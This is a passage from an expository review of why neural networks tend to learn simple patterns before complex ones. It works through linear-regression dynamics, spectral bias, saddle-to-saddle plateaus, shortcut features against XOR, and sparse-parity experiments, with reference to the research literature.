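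The order could also come from how often the patterns occur. Pythia models train on about two million tokens per step. If "the" makes up 5% of them, a model has seen it ten million times by step 100, while it may have seen a particular five-word phrase only once or twice. Chang and colleagues found that models learn to predict common tokens earlier than rare ones. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, in training runs with up to 300 billion tokens. The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped over a short period and levelled off again. It tended to drop earlier for tokens that a model could predict from a short context, but the timing was also consistent with how common the tokens were. Comparing pairs of words with longer phrases that are equally rare could separate the two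 explanations.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) comes close to this with artificial data. It trained small transformers on sequences of 32 tokens, with randomly drawn probabilities for which token follows which. No particular sequence of tokens is common across the whole training set, so a model has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence in front of it. The models still learned in stages, with long periods of little progress between sudden improvements, and began to use the token two places back only at the end. The paper explains that training slows down when a model uses only shorter sequences because the gradient there is almost zero. In this setting, at least, the order can't be due to some sequences being more common than others.

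## Theory of why simple patterns would come first

Many of the experiments don't show whether networks learn a pattern early because it is simple or because it is common. Theory can help by identifying which property of a pattern determines how fast gradient descent learns it. In linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, that property is how much the data vary along the pattern.

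### Strong directions in linear regression

Suppose a model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and the correct answer is *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂. The two inputs average zero and are uncorrelated. If the loss is half the average squared error, its gradient for weight *w*ᵢ is λᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ), where λᵢ is the variance of input *i*. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore multiplies the gap between *w*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. After *t* steps, the fraction of the gap that remains is

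(1 − ηλᵢ)^*t* ≈ e^(−ηλᵢ*t*).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and variances of 1 and 0.01, the two weights improve at very different speeds.

| Steps | Error left when λ = 1 | Error left when λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 0.7% |

Raising the learning rate η can't remove the difference, because training becomes unstable once η exceeds 2 divided by the largest λ. If the inputs are correlated, the same calculation applies to the data's principal components. These are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector.

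The model in this example learns the input with the higher variance first. Neither input is simpler than the other, and if we multiplied *x*₂ by 100, its variance would rise to 100 and the model would learn it first. We can even make the model learn a complicated pattern first. Suppose we describe each mango by two inputs, sin(1000 × softness) scaled to a variance of 1 and softness scaled to a variance of 0.01. If the answer depends on both, gradient descent learns the sine pattern 100 times as fast as the linear trend in softness.

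In photographs, the directions with the most variance tend to be simple ones. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that we can't explain why networks succeed on new images without looking at the structure of the images. They describe photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, in which the strength of a brightness pattern fell roughly with the square of its spatial frequency. A pattern with ten times as many light and dark bands across the picture would then have about a hundredth of the variance, which is the difference in the table. A linear model trained on such pictures learns to use large patches of light and dark long before fine texture. This order comes from the photographs, so if every direction had the same variance, as in Hacohen and colleagues' dataset of random numbers, the model would learn them all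 at the same rate.

A direction also has large variance when many examples share it, so this mechanism is closely related to the explanation based on examples whose gradients align.

### The same calculation for a network

A network's output isn't a weighted sum of its inputs, but a small change in its weights changes the output almost linearly. Let *f*(*x*) be the output for input *x*, and let ∇*f*(*x*) be its gradient with respect to the weights. With squared loss, a training step on example *x*′ changes the weights by −η × error × ∇*f*(*x*′). The output for another input *x* then changes by about −η × error × *K*(*x*, *x*′), where

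*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′).

*K* is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much learning from one example affects the output for another. Its values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix, and the component of the errors along each eigenvector of that matrix shrinks at a rate proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue. The eigenvalues depend on the architecture and the current weights as well as the data.

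In an ordinary network, *K* changes during training, so these rates change too. In a very wide network with suitable scaling, *K* barely changes, and we get the same exponential decay as in linear regression. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that training decomposes in this way. It also shows that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, networks with far more weights than they need learn lower-degree spherical harmonics more easily. On a circle, the lower-degree harmonics are sines and cosines with fewer oscillations.

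This goes further than the result for linear regression because it gives a reason why the patterns a network learns quickly would be simple, even when no direction in the data is stronger than another. Belrose and colleagues note that the kernels of common architectures strongly favour simple functions.

### Why a network starts out almost linear

Kalimeris and colleagues found that a linear classifier accounts for most of a network's early success. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves the stronger result that, early in training, the outputs of a two-layer, fully connected network are close to those of a linear model trained alongside it.

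The proof depends on the geometry of inputs with many dimensions. Under its assumptions, all inputs have about the same length and any two are almost perpendicular. Let ρ be the dot product of two inputs divided by the number of inputs *d*. For two different examples, ρ is typically about 1/√*d*, or 0.018 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The kernel is roughly a smooth function of ρ, so we can expand it:

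*K* ≈ *a*₀ + *a*₁ρ + *a*₂ρ² + …

The first two terms are the kernel of a linear model with a constant added. The third involves ρ², which is about 0.0003. Hu and colleagues prove that, even across very many pairs of examples, such small terms don't add up enough in any direction to matter early in training.

When only the first layer trains, the guarantee lasts for a number of steps proportional to *d* log *d* / η. It requires many input dimensions, and both the network's width and the number of examples must be somewhat larger than *d*. The inputs must be mixtures of independent components without extreme values, and no direction may have a variance far above the average. Photographs probably violate this last condition, because their coarse patterns are much stronger than their fine ones.

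Hu and colleagues therefore also tested the idea on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and horses, shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with four hidden layers. For about 1,000 steps, both had almost the same test loss as the linear model, and their outputs for randomly chosen photographs nearly matched the linear model's. Matching outputs are better evidence of a shared function than matching sets of correct answers. After those 1,000 or so steps, the networks began to learn what a linear function of the pixels can't express.

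The network's early function isn't always linear. When the second layer also trains, the matching model may need an extra term that depends on the length (norm) of the input vector, which for a photograph measures overall brightness or contrast. The theorem also covers only inputs like the training data, so the decision boundary can be irregular elsewhere, as Kalimeris and colleagues warned.

The theorem's only condition on the labels is that they are bounded. A network that meets the theorem's assumptions therefore starts out almost linear even if the labels are random or follow a parity rule. The best linear model for parity always outputs zero, so the network would make no progress on parity while it is almost linear. Early linearity limits which patterns a network can find at first, but it doesn't guarantee that the data contain such a pattern.

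### Why low frequencies come before high ones

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, which ranged from 5 to 50 oscillations over the interval from 0 to 1. The network fitted the slower waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest, so the waves' heights don't explain the order.

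One reason a network would learn slow waves before fast ones is that fast waves are steeper. A wave of amplitude 1 with 5 oscillations per unit of input has a maximum slope of 2π × 5, or about 31, while one with 50 oscillations reaches about 314. The size of a network's weights limits how steep its output can be, and weights grow only gradually during training. Rahaman and colleagues found that the weights did grow as the network fitted higher frequencies.

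They also derived a limit on the speed of learning. For a network whose units replace negative results with zero, the error at frequency *k* can't change faster than a constant times *k*^(−Δ), where Δ is between 1 and the number of inputs. With Δ = 1, the limit for 50 oscillations is a tenth of the limit for 5. The argument assumes plain gradient descent and a fixed target that is steeper than the network's initial function. This is only an upper limit, so it can explain why networks learn high frequencies slowly, but it doesn't prove that they learn low ones quickly.

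The experiment used Adam, so low frequencies can come first even with an optimiser that favours simple boundaries less than gradient descent does.

Rahaman and colleagues also showed how spectral bias could produce the result with random labels. They trained a network to distinguish two handwritten digits after adding a wave to the target values. A low-frequency wave lowered the network's best validation performance, but a high-frequency wave hardly affected it, because the network learned the digits before it fitted that wave. Random labels contain all frequencies equally, so much of their noise is high-frequency, and a network should be slow to fit it.

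But the frequency that matters is measured in the space of inputs, so a pattern that changes quickly along the data can still be simple for the network. In another experiment, the inputs lay on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, and the target was a set of waves along that curve. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the fast waves. A flower with 20 petals, whose edge moves between 0.5 and 1.5 from the centre, shows why. The answer to "is this point more than 1 from the centre?" changes 40 times along the edge, but the boundary in the plane is a single circle.

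### Plateaus when training starts from small weights

Exponential decay at fixed rates gives a smooth learning curve, but some networks alternate between long plateaus and sudden improvements. We can see why by returning to weights that are each a product of two numbers. Suppose the correct value of the product is *s*, the input has a variance of 1 and both numbers start at a small value ε. At first both grow only as fast as e^(*st*), and the product is half learned at about

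*t* = ln(√*s* / ε) / *s*.

If ε is 0.001 and two such products have correct values 1 and 0.5, the first is half learned at time 6.9 and the second at time 13.1. Little changes between about 8 and 11, when the first product is close to its correct value and the second is still small. If ε is 0.000001 instead, this plateau lasts from about 15 to 25.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this idea to several kinds of network. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but moving the weights in some directions would lower the loss. The paper proves that if training would stop at some solution in a narrow network, a wider network of the same kind has a zero-gradient setting that computes the same function. Under mild conditions, that setting is a saddle unless the narrow network's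 solution is already good enough.

The path between saddles can also keep a wide network simple. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and are equivalent to one unit. In the networks that Zhang and colleagues analyse, training from small initial weights brings the weights close to such arrangements. The network first approaches the best solution with one effective unit, stays near that saddle for a while, and then moves towards a solution with two.

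What counts as simple depends on the architecture. In a ReLU network, which replaces negative values with zero, a simple function has few kinks, because each unit adds one. In a convolutional network it uses few filters, and in a transformer it uses few attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a text. In a linear network it has low rank, meaning that the map from inputs to outputs uses few independent directions.

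In linear networks, the data determine the order of the stages, because the directions most strongly correlated with the outputs grow first. In some attention models, random differences between the starting weights decide which unit grows first. Each unit grows at a rate that depends on the square of its size, which amplifies small differences. For example, if two units start at 0.010 and 0.009 and follow *dv*/*dt* = *v*², the second is still only 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

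Zhang and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations. Adding units shortened the plateaus in a linear attention model but barely affected a linear network. When all directions were equally correlated with the outputs, the linear network went directly from no function to the full solution. Small starting weights are therefore not enough to make a network learn simple solutions first.

The analysis assumes very small training steps and covers only certain two-layer networks in detail, partly with heuristic arguments. Large random starting weights generally remove the stages. With intermediate starting weights, the plateaus are less pronounced, but the order of learning remains roughly the same. Networks with the S-shaped function tanh start with one effective direction but in general probably don't go on to visit saddles. A linear network with a single output needs only one effective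 unit, so it has no sequence of stages.

More complete results exist for narrower cases. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) fully describes training when each input's weight is a product of two numbers, in the limit where the starting weights approach zero. The model starts using inputs one after another until it reaches the solution with the smallest total absolute weight. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses how training leaves the first saddle in deep networks. Along the best escape direction, the strongest component of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. The guaranteed factor is only 2 in layer 16, so the result is a weaker form of the one-unit stage in shallower models.

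### More complex statistics without a more complex function

A classifier can use increasingly complex information about the data without its own function becoming more complex. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* shows this with a perceptron, a single unit that applies an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of its inputs. The perceptron's decision boundary is always flat, so training can only move and turn it.

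We can see why it would use class averages first by returning to linear regression. If we collect the weights in a list *w* and the covariances in a matrix Σ, the gradient is

Σ*w* − average of *yx*.

The first term, which contains the covariances, hardly matters until the weights have grown from near zero. If the labels *y* are +1 and −1 and the classes are equally common, the second term is half the difference between the class averages. The perceptron's S-shaped curve adds terms that multiply several weights together, and these bring in relations among larger groups of inputs.

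Suppose good mangoes are on average 2 units browner and 2 units softer than bad ones. Within each class, colour and softness both follow a bell curve, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. A classifier that uses only the averages gives the two inputs equal weight and is right 74% of the time. One that also uses the variances gives softness nine times the weight of colour and is right 85% of the time. Both classifiers have straight-line boundaries, but at different angles.

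The researchers trained deep networks on artificial versions of CIFAR-10. In the simplest version that included both averages and covariances, they drew each class's images from a bell-curve distribution that matched those statistics. For about the first 50 steps, or about an eighth of an epoch, an 18-layer residual network trained on these blurry images classified real photographs as accurately as one trained on real photographs. With more realistic images from two kinds of image-generating network, the match lasted about 1,000 steps for one kind and 2,000 for the other. Other architectures, including a vision transformer, also learned the simpler statistics first, as did a residual network already trained on ImageNet.

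The 50-step result supports the claim that averages and covariances are enough for a network's early accuracy. The later results don't show that networks then use relations among three pixels, then four, and so on. The researchers couldn't build datasets that add these relations one order at a time, because no distribution has nonzero statistics of only the first three or four orders. The two image generators are better described as producing successively closer imitations of the photographs. Two networks with equal accuracy may also give different answers.

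### Learning features increases the head start

A theory with a fixed kernel underestimates the difference between easy and hard examples. George and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that keeps the network close to its linear approximation. If *f*₀ is the network's initial output and *f* its current output, they replaced *f* with

*f*₀ + α(*f* − *f*₀)

and divided the learning rate by α². With α = 1, this is ordinary training. With α = 100, very small changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the kernel hardly changes and the network doesn't learn new features.

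They sorted the CIFAR-10 training photographs by how often networks that hadn't trained on them classified them correctly. Networks learned the easy photographs faster under both kinds of training, but their head start over the hard ones was larger under ordinary training. Because ordinary training is faster overall, they compared the two at equal average loss instead of at equal numbers of steps. But the difficulty scores probably came from networks trained in the ordinary way, which could make the scores a better measure of difficulty for ordinary training.

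George and colleagues avoided that problem in an experiment where they gave 15% of the photographs wrong labels. Both networks at first learned only the correct labels. The linearised network started to memorise wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled photographs had fallen to about 1.5. The ordinary network didn't start until its own loss on those photographs had fallen to about 1.25, so it learned more of the shared patterns first.

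The model with products of weights suggests why. If one pattern grows twice as fast as another, a fixed kernel has learned 29% of the weaker pattern by the time it has learned half of the stronger one. With products that start from 0.001, the figure is only 0.2%, because each weight in a product grows faster as the other grows. This increases the advantage of whichever pattern the network learns fastest, whether or not it is simple.

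### Which functions fit most settings of the weights

Other theories explain why training ends with a simple function but don't explain much about the order of learning. According to the volume hypothesis, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up far more space than those that do badly. Training would then tend to find good solutions because there are more of them. One proposed reason for this imbalance is that simple functions correspond to many more settings than complex ones.

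We could test this by guessing weights at random until a network fits its training set. If one guess in 1,000 fits, we need about 1,000 guesses on average, but if fits are a billion times rarer, the search is impractical. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, earlier researchers tried random guessing with at most 32 training examples and got networks that did worse on new data than networks trained with SGD. Others estimated the volumes for larger training sets and found that typical solutions often did as well as SGD's solutions or better.

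The 2026 study tested whether the amount of training data was the reason. It used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, the smallest with 75,958 weights, and trained them on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. Even the smallest network has 2^75,958 possible settings, too many to check. The researchers instead estimated how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that avoids combinations it has already visited often. The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. So the volume hypothesis seems to explain more of a network's success, and the training method less, when there is more data.

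Random guessing has no early and late stages, so this account alone doesn't predict a learning order. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* that random noise in training reshapes the kernel so that the network learns fastest in the directions that the most weight settings can produce. These are the smooth directions in networks that replace negative results with zero. Their derivation assumes squared loss and a particular form of noise, and the effect disappears without noise. But Rahaman and colleagues still saw low frequencies first when they used the whole training set at every step, which removes the noise from random batches. Such noise may strengthen the order but isn't necessary for it.

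A preference for simple functions among random networks also has to persist through training. Das and colleagues found that the scale of the starting weights had a strong effect under SGD with a low learning rate, but this effect mostly disappeared under Adam, where test accuracy varied by only 4.3 percentage points across the same scales. Training for 5,000 epochs didn't remove SGD's dependence on the starting weights, although a higher learning rate combined with a penalty on large weights nearly did. The volume of different solutions therefore can't alone determine which one training finds.

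### More data instead of more training

The description-length account also concerns which function a network ends up with. As Marty and colleagues formulate it, a learner picks the rule with the lowest total cost in bits, which for *N* examples is

length of the rule + *N* × extra bits needed per example,

where the extra bits make up for the rule's imperfect predictions.

Suppose a network has to tell small digits from large ones, and the colour of each digit usually matches the label. A rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.2 extra bits per example. A rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits to describe and needs 0.05 extra bits per example. A third rule takes 10,000 bits to describe and needs 0.01 extra bits per example, because it also uses a watermark that shows which source an image came from and therefore how reliably its colour predicts the label.

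| Number of examples | Colour | Shape | Shape, colour and watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,150 | 10,010 |
| 100,000 | 20,100 | 6,100 | 11,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,100 | 51,100 | 20,000 |

The shortest description uses colour for the smallest dataset, shape for the middle one, and colour, shape and watermark together for the largest. More data helps the learner at first because it makes shape worth using. It can later hurt the learner by making watermarks worth using too, if images from a new source have unfamiliar ones. Marty and colleagues built a version of MNIST with these three clues and report that networks relied on them in the order the theory predicts.

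These changes happen between networks trained on different amounts of data. With a fixed training set, the theory gives one best rule, and a network could reach it directly or by learning simpler ones first. The perceptron that learned averages before covariances went through a similar sequence when the researchers gave it more data instead of training it for longer. With few examples, it did equally well whether its training data came from the real distribution or from the bell-curve imitation. The real data gave better results only with more examples.

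When a language model sees each text only once, every training step also adds new data, so a single run can't show whether the model starts learning complex patterns because it has trained for longer or because it has seen more examples. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to train on datasets of different sizes for the same number of steps and check whether the shift to complex patterns happens at the same step in each run.

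## Experiments in which the simple and the complex pattern are known

Nobody knows all the patterns in a collection of photographs or texts, so researchers have to judge simplicity from the network itself or from a second model. They can avoid this by building a dataset around patterns of known complexity and checking which ones a network learns. On some of these datasets, networks learn the simple pattern and then the complex one. On others, they never learn the complex one. Some of the datasets contain no simple pattern.

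### A shortcut and an XOR rule

Suppose a mango is good if it is brown and hard or green and soft, and bad otherwise. This is called the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, because a good mango is either brown or soft but not both. It is the earlier rule *x*₁*x*₂ with the labels swapped, so neither colour nor softness predicts the label on its own. Suppose also that the seller puts a sticker on every mango whose colour matches the label 90% of the time. The sticker's colour is a shortcut, an easy pattern that usually agrees with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it.

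LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse this task with *d* inputs, each +1 or −1. Two inputs determine the label through XOR, a third is the shortcut and the rest are random. The shortcut disagrees with the label on a share λ of the examples. They use a network with one hidden layer and train it by SGD, with fresh examples in every batch. Such a network needs only four hidden units to compute the XOR rule, as

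½(|*x*₁ − *x*₂| − |*x*₁ + *x*₂|),

where each absolute value takes two units. They divide training into three phases:

1. Each hidden unit has an output weight, whose sign determines the class the unit counts towards. Very quickly, the unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign.
2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The weights that detect XOR can grow exponentially too, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √*d*, because it comes only from examples where *x*₁ and *x*₂ decide whether the unit is on. By the end of this phase, the network follows the shortcut on almost every example.
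3. The network is now confidently right on most examples, so they contribute little to the gradient. The shortcut weights grow more slowly, and the XOR weights hardly grow at all. This phase takes up most of the training.

The theorem covers extremely reliable shortcuts, for which λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as the number of inputs grows. Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. The shortcut causes this failure, since about the same amount of training would have been enough to learn XOR without it. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proved that learning XOR takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, apart from logarithmic factors. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, proved a similar result for normally distributed inputs, where many examples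 lie very close to the boundary.

The third phase changes if the shortcut is wrong on a large enough fixed share of examples. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, several units began to detect XOR around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. With less reliable shortcuts, the network eventually classified both groups of examples perfectly. They prove this only for a simplified model with one unit. But the network learns the shortcut before XOR, as the simple-first claim predicts, and reliability can't explain that order, because only the XOR rule is always right.

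### Why a reliable shortcut slows the other pattern

Suppose a network has learned a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and is exactly as confident as that justifies. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on 90% of the examples and 0.1 on the rest. With the usual loss function, each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. The average push towards the true rule is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A network without the shortcut would start by giving both labels a probability of 0.5, so the push would be 0.5. In general, the shortcut multiplies the push by

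4λ(1 − λ).

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derived this factor in *Complexity Matters*. LaBonte and Muthukumar also worked out when the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight in their simplified one-unit model. The last column below gives this time, calculated with their formula for an XOR weight that starts at 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Shortcut is right on | Push towards the true rule, relative to no shortcut | Time until XOR overtakes |
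|---|---|---|
| 90% of examples | 0.36 | 18 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 571 |

The formula for the overtaking time isn't reliable when the shortcut is nearly useless. It sets each unit's output weight equal to its shortcut weight, so with a useless shortcut the unit would never learn XOR either.

Qiu and colleagues tested the slowdown with parities, which are products of several inputs. In one dataset the true rule was a parity of ten inputs, and the shortcut was a parity of four others that matched the label 90% of the time. They trained networks with 100 hidden units on fresh examples and counted the epochs until the networks had nearly learned the true rule. This took longer when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the true rule slowed the networks down. Reliability made little difference up to a threshold, after which training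 took much longer. The networks still eventually learned the true rule perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time.

The networks used largely separate hidden units for the shortcut and the rule. A shortcut that was right about 60% of the time faded once the network had learned the true rule, while more reliable ones remained. Retraining the last layer on balanced data improved accuracy mainly by reducing the weights from the shortcut units. This probably also explains why Vasudeva and colleagues could recover so much information about cars and trucks from a network that mostly relied on digits.

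### Networks that learn only the simple pattern

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity as the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. They built datasets from two main kinds of feature. A linear feature is between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one threshold separates the classes. The classes alternate several times along the range of a slab feature, so a feature with five slabs needs four thresholds.

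One dataset had a linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict every label. To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's values with values drawn at random from the whole dataset, which removed its connection to the label. They then scored how well the network's outputs still separated the classes, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. The score fell to 0.5 when they randomised the linear feature. When they randomised all 49 slab features at once, it stayed at 1.0 and the network's confidence hardly changed. A network with 2,000 hidden units also relied only on the simple feature when the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Without the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slab features and classified everything correctly.

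An image version of the experiment used pictures of a digit above a vehicle, like those of Vasudeva and colleagues, but both the digit and the vehicle always matched the label. Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, relied entirely on the digit. Randomising the vehicle photographs had no effect, although a network trained on those photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

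Learning only the simple pattern is a stronger result than learning it first, because a network that learns it first may still learn the complex one later and use both. A network that never learns the complex pattern, like the one that kept a straight boundary under gradient descent, fits only the first half of the claim that networks learn simple patterns first and complex ones later. It also fails on any new data where the simple pattern no longer holds, however long it has trained.

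We should expect something close to this when the shortcut is never wrong, because the factor 4λ(1 − λ) is then zero and, once the network is confident, almost nothing pushes it towards the other pattern. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and data with a linear feature, a three-slab feature and random noise. The three-slab feature is 0 for one class and +1 or −1, equally often, for the other. Its average is the same in both classes, so like colour in the XOR task, it has no linear relationship with the label. After a fixed number of steps, the weight on the linear feature is larger than the weight on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later established simplicity bias for such networks with a more general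 definition of a feature.

More surprisingly, the networks relied only on a linear feature even when it was noisy. The feature carried no information for 10% of the examples, so the best classifier using it alone would be right 95% of the time. The dataset also included seven-slab features that predicted the label perfectly, and a network trained on these alone reached 100%. Yet six fully connected networks trained on the full dataset had test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%, even after an extensive search over training settings.

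The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted most of the examples that the linear feature couldn't classify, but in a way that didn't help on new data. They apparently learned the simple pattern and then memorised examples, without learning a complex pattern that would have explained every example.

Memorisation may explain why Shah and colleagues' networks never learned the complex pattern, while Qiu and colleagues' networks did, even with a shortcut that was right 99% of the time. Shah and colleagues used a fixed training set, so their networks could memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, after which training on those exceptions no longer moved the networks towards the complex pattern. In Qiu and colleagues' main experiments the examples were always new, so the exceptions continued to affect training until the network learned the rule behind them.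 The two groups also used different kinds of pattern, which might also account for the different results. A direct test would be to train Shah and colleagues' networks on fresh examples and see whether they learn the complex pattern.

Randomising a feature also can't reveal information about the slabs or the trucks that the hidden layers contain but the last layer doesn't use.

### Patterns with no simple first step

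In the sparse parity problem, each input is 1 or −1, and the label is the product of *k* of the *n* inputs. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses this problem because knowing only some of the relevant inputs doesn't help predict the label. If the label is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, the product *x*₁*x*₂ agrees with it exactly half the time, as does any product of the wrong inputs. A network therefore can't improve its accuracy by learning a simpler function first.

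Networks can still learn sparse parities when *k* is small. With *n* = 50 inputs, of which *k* = 3 are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets of relevant inputs. Fully connected networks, transformers and several less common architectures all solved problems of this kind. In most cases, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. The number of training steps needed grew roughly as a power of *n*, with a larger exponent for larger *k*.

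Two results suggest that SGD does not find the right set of inputs by trying sets at random, even though learning shows a long plateau and then a jump. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs on one problem came close to doing so. The time a network needed also depended mostly on its starting weights, not on which examples it saw.

Barak and colleagues explain the progress through the gradient of a single unit that starts with equal weights on all inputs. The unit is on when most inputs are +1, so its gradient for input *i* depends on how the majority value of the inputs correlates with the label multiplied by *xᵢ*. If input *i* is one of the *k* relevant ones, multiplying by *xᵢ* removes it from the label and leaves a product of *k* − 1 inputs. Otherwise the result is a product of *k* + 1 inputs. The majority correlates more weakly with longer products,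 so the relevant inputs have slightly different gradients from the rest. Training gradually amplifies this difference, but it doesn't show in the accuracy until near the end.

So the network does make gradual progress, but not by learning functions of increasing complexity that predict better and better. This limits the simple-first claim to data with useful simple patterns. Qiu and colleagues' staircase functions provide a contrast. They start from the sum

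*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + …

and take its sign as the label. Each term makes the next one easier to find, and networks learn the terms in order, beginning with *x*₁. The time needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, not exponentially as it does for a parity. The two functions can involve the same inputs, but only the staircase has simple parts that help with prediction.

Networks can also memorise examples before they learn the pattern, or instead of learning it. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained fully connected networks and small transformers on parities in which about half the input bits matter. Both kinds of network reliably learned a 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. With 18 bits, the transformer's results depended heavily on the number of examples and training steps.

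| Training examples | Steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The transformer memorised the examples when it had few of them, and learned nothing when it had many but trained only briefly. It found the rule every time only with many examples and ten times as many steps. Training on a tenth of the 80,000 examples for most of the run, then on all of them, worked better than switching to the full set earlier. All the examples came from the same parity, so ordering the data can help even when simple cases don't come first.

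Paren also replaced some labels with wrong ones. The transformers were less affected by this noise than the fully connected networks, which often memorised the wrong labels. But the fully connected networks did better on longer parities, especially with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting and were trained with different settings, so we can't attribute the difference to architecture alone.

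### Features in an image network

Researchers can also look for simple and complex features inside a network trained on ordinary photographs. This evidence is less direct because the experimenter doesn't choose the features, but it shows what happens outside artificial tasks. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and extracted 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activity, such as one that responds to grass or whiskers.

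They measured a feature's complexity by how early in the network a linear model could read it off. If *I*ₗ is the amount of information about the feature that a linear model can extract from layer *l*, the complexity is

1 − (average of *I*ₗ over all layers).

Features for sky, grass and straight lines had low scores, while those for ears, whiskers and insect legs had high ones. A second score, averaged over epochs instead of layers, measured how late in training each feature became readable. The two scores correlated at about 0.5, so complex features tended to appear later.

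Part of this correlation may come from how they measured it. A linear model can probably read the colour of the sky from a network that has barely been trained, because the colour is already in the pixels. The feature would then count as both simple and early, although the network had learned nothing about skies. They also took the features from the finished network, which leaves out any that the network used early in training and later stopped using.

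Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of features at each epoch and measured each feature's importance by how much it contributed to the class scores. After one epoch, the important features were no simpler than the others, but by epoch 90 the network clearly relied more on simple features. The average complexity of all features rose quickly and then levelled off, while that of the most important 1% fell during training. The network came to compute these features in earlier layers.

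This result may not contradict the simple-first claim, even though the preference for simple features was absent early and strong at the end. In Mangalam and Prabhu's experiments, the head start of the shallow-learnable examples sometimes peaked within a fifth of an epoch, so a phase in which ResNet-50 relied on simple features could have ended before Fel and colleagues' first measurement. Fel and colleagues also warn that the complexity score assumes each layer makes its information as easy to read as possible, which isn't true early in training, so a simple feature could get a high score because the network hadn't yet found an easy way to compute it. The later fall in complexity would then partly reflect better computation of the same features.

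The order in which networks learn simple and complex patterns is also mixed in some artificial data. When Qiu and colleagues used a staircase of 7 inputs as the shortcut and one of 14 inputs as the true rule, networks learned the early terms of both at the same time. Simple terms came first within each staircase, but the shortcut as a whole didn't come before the rule.

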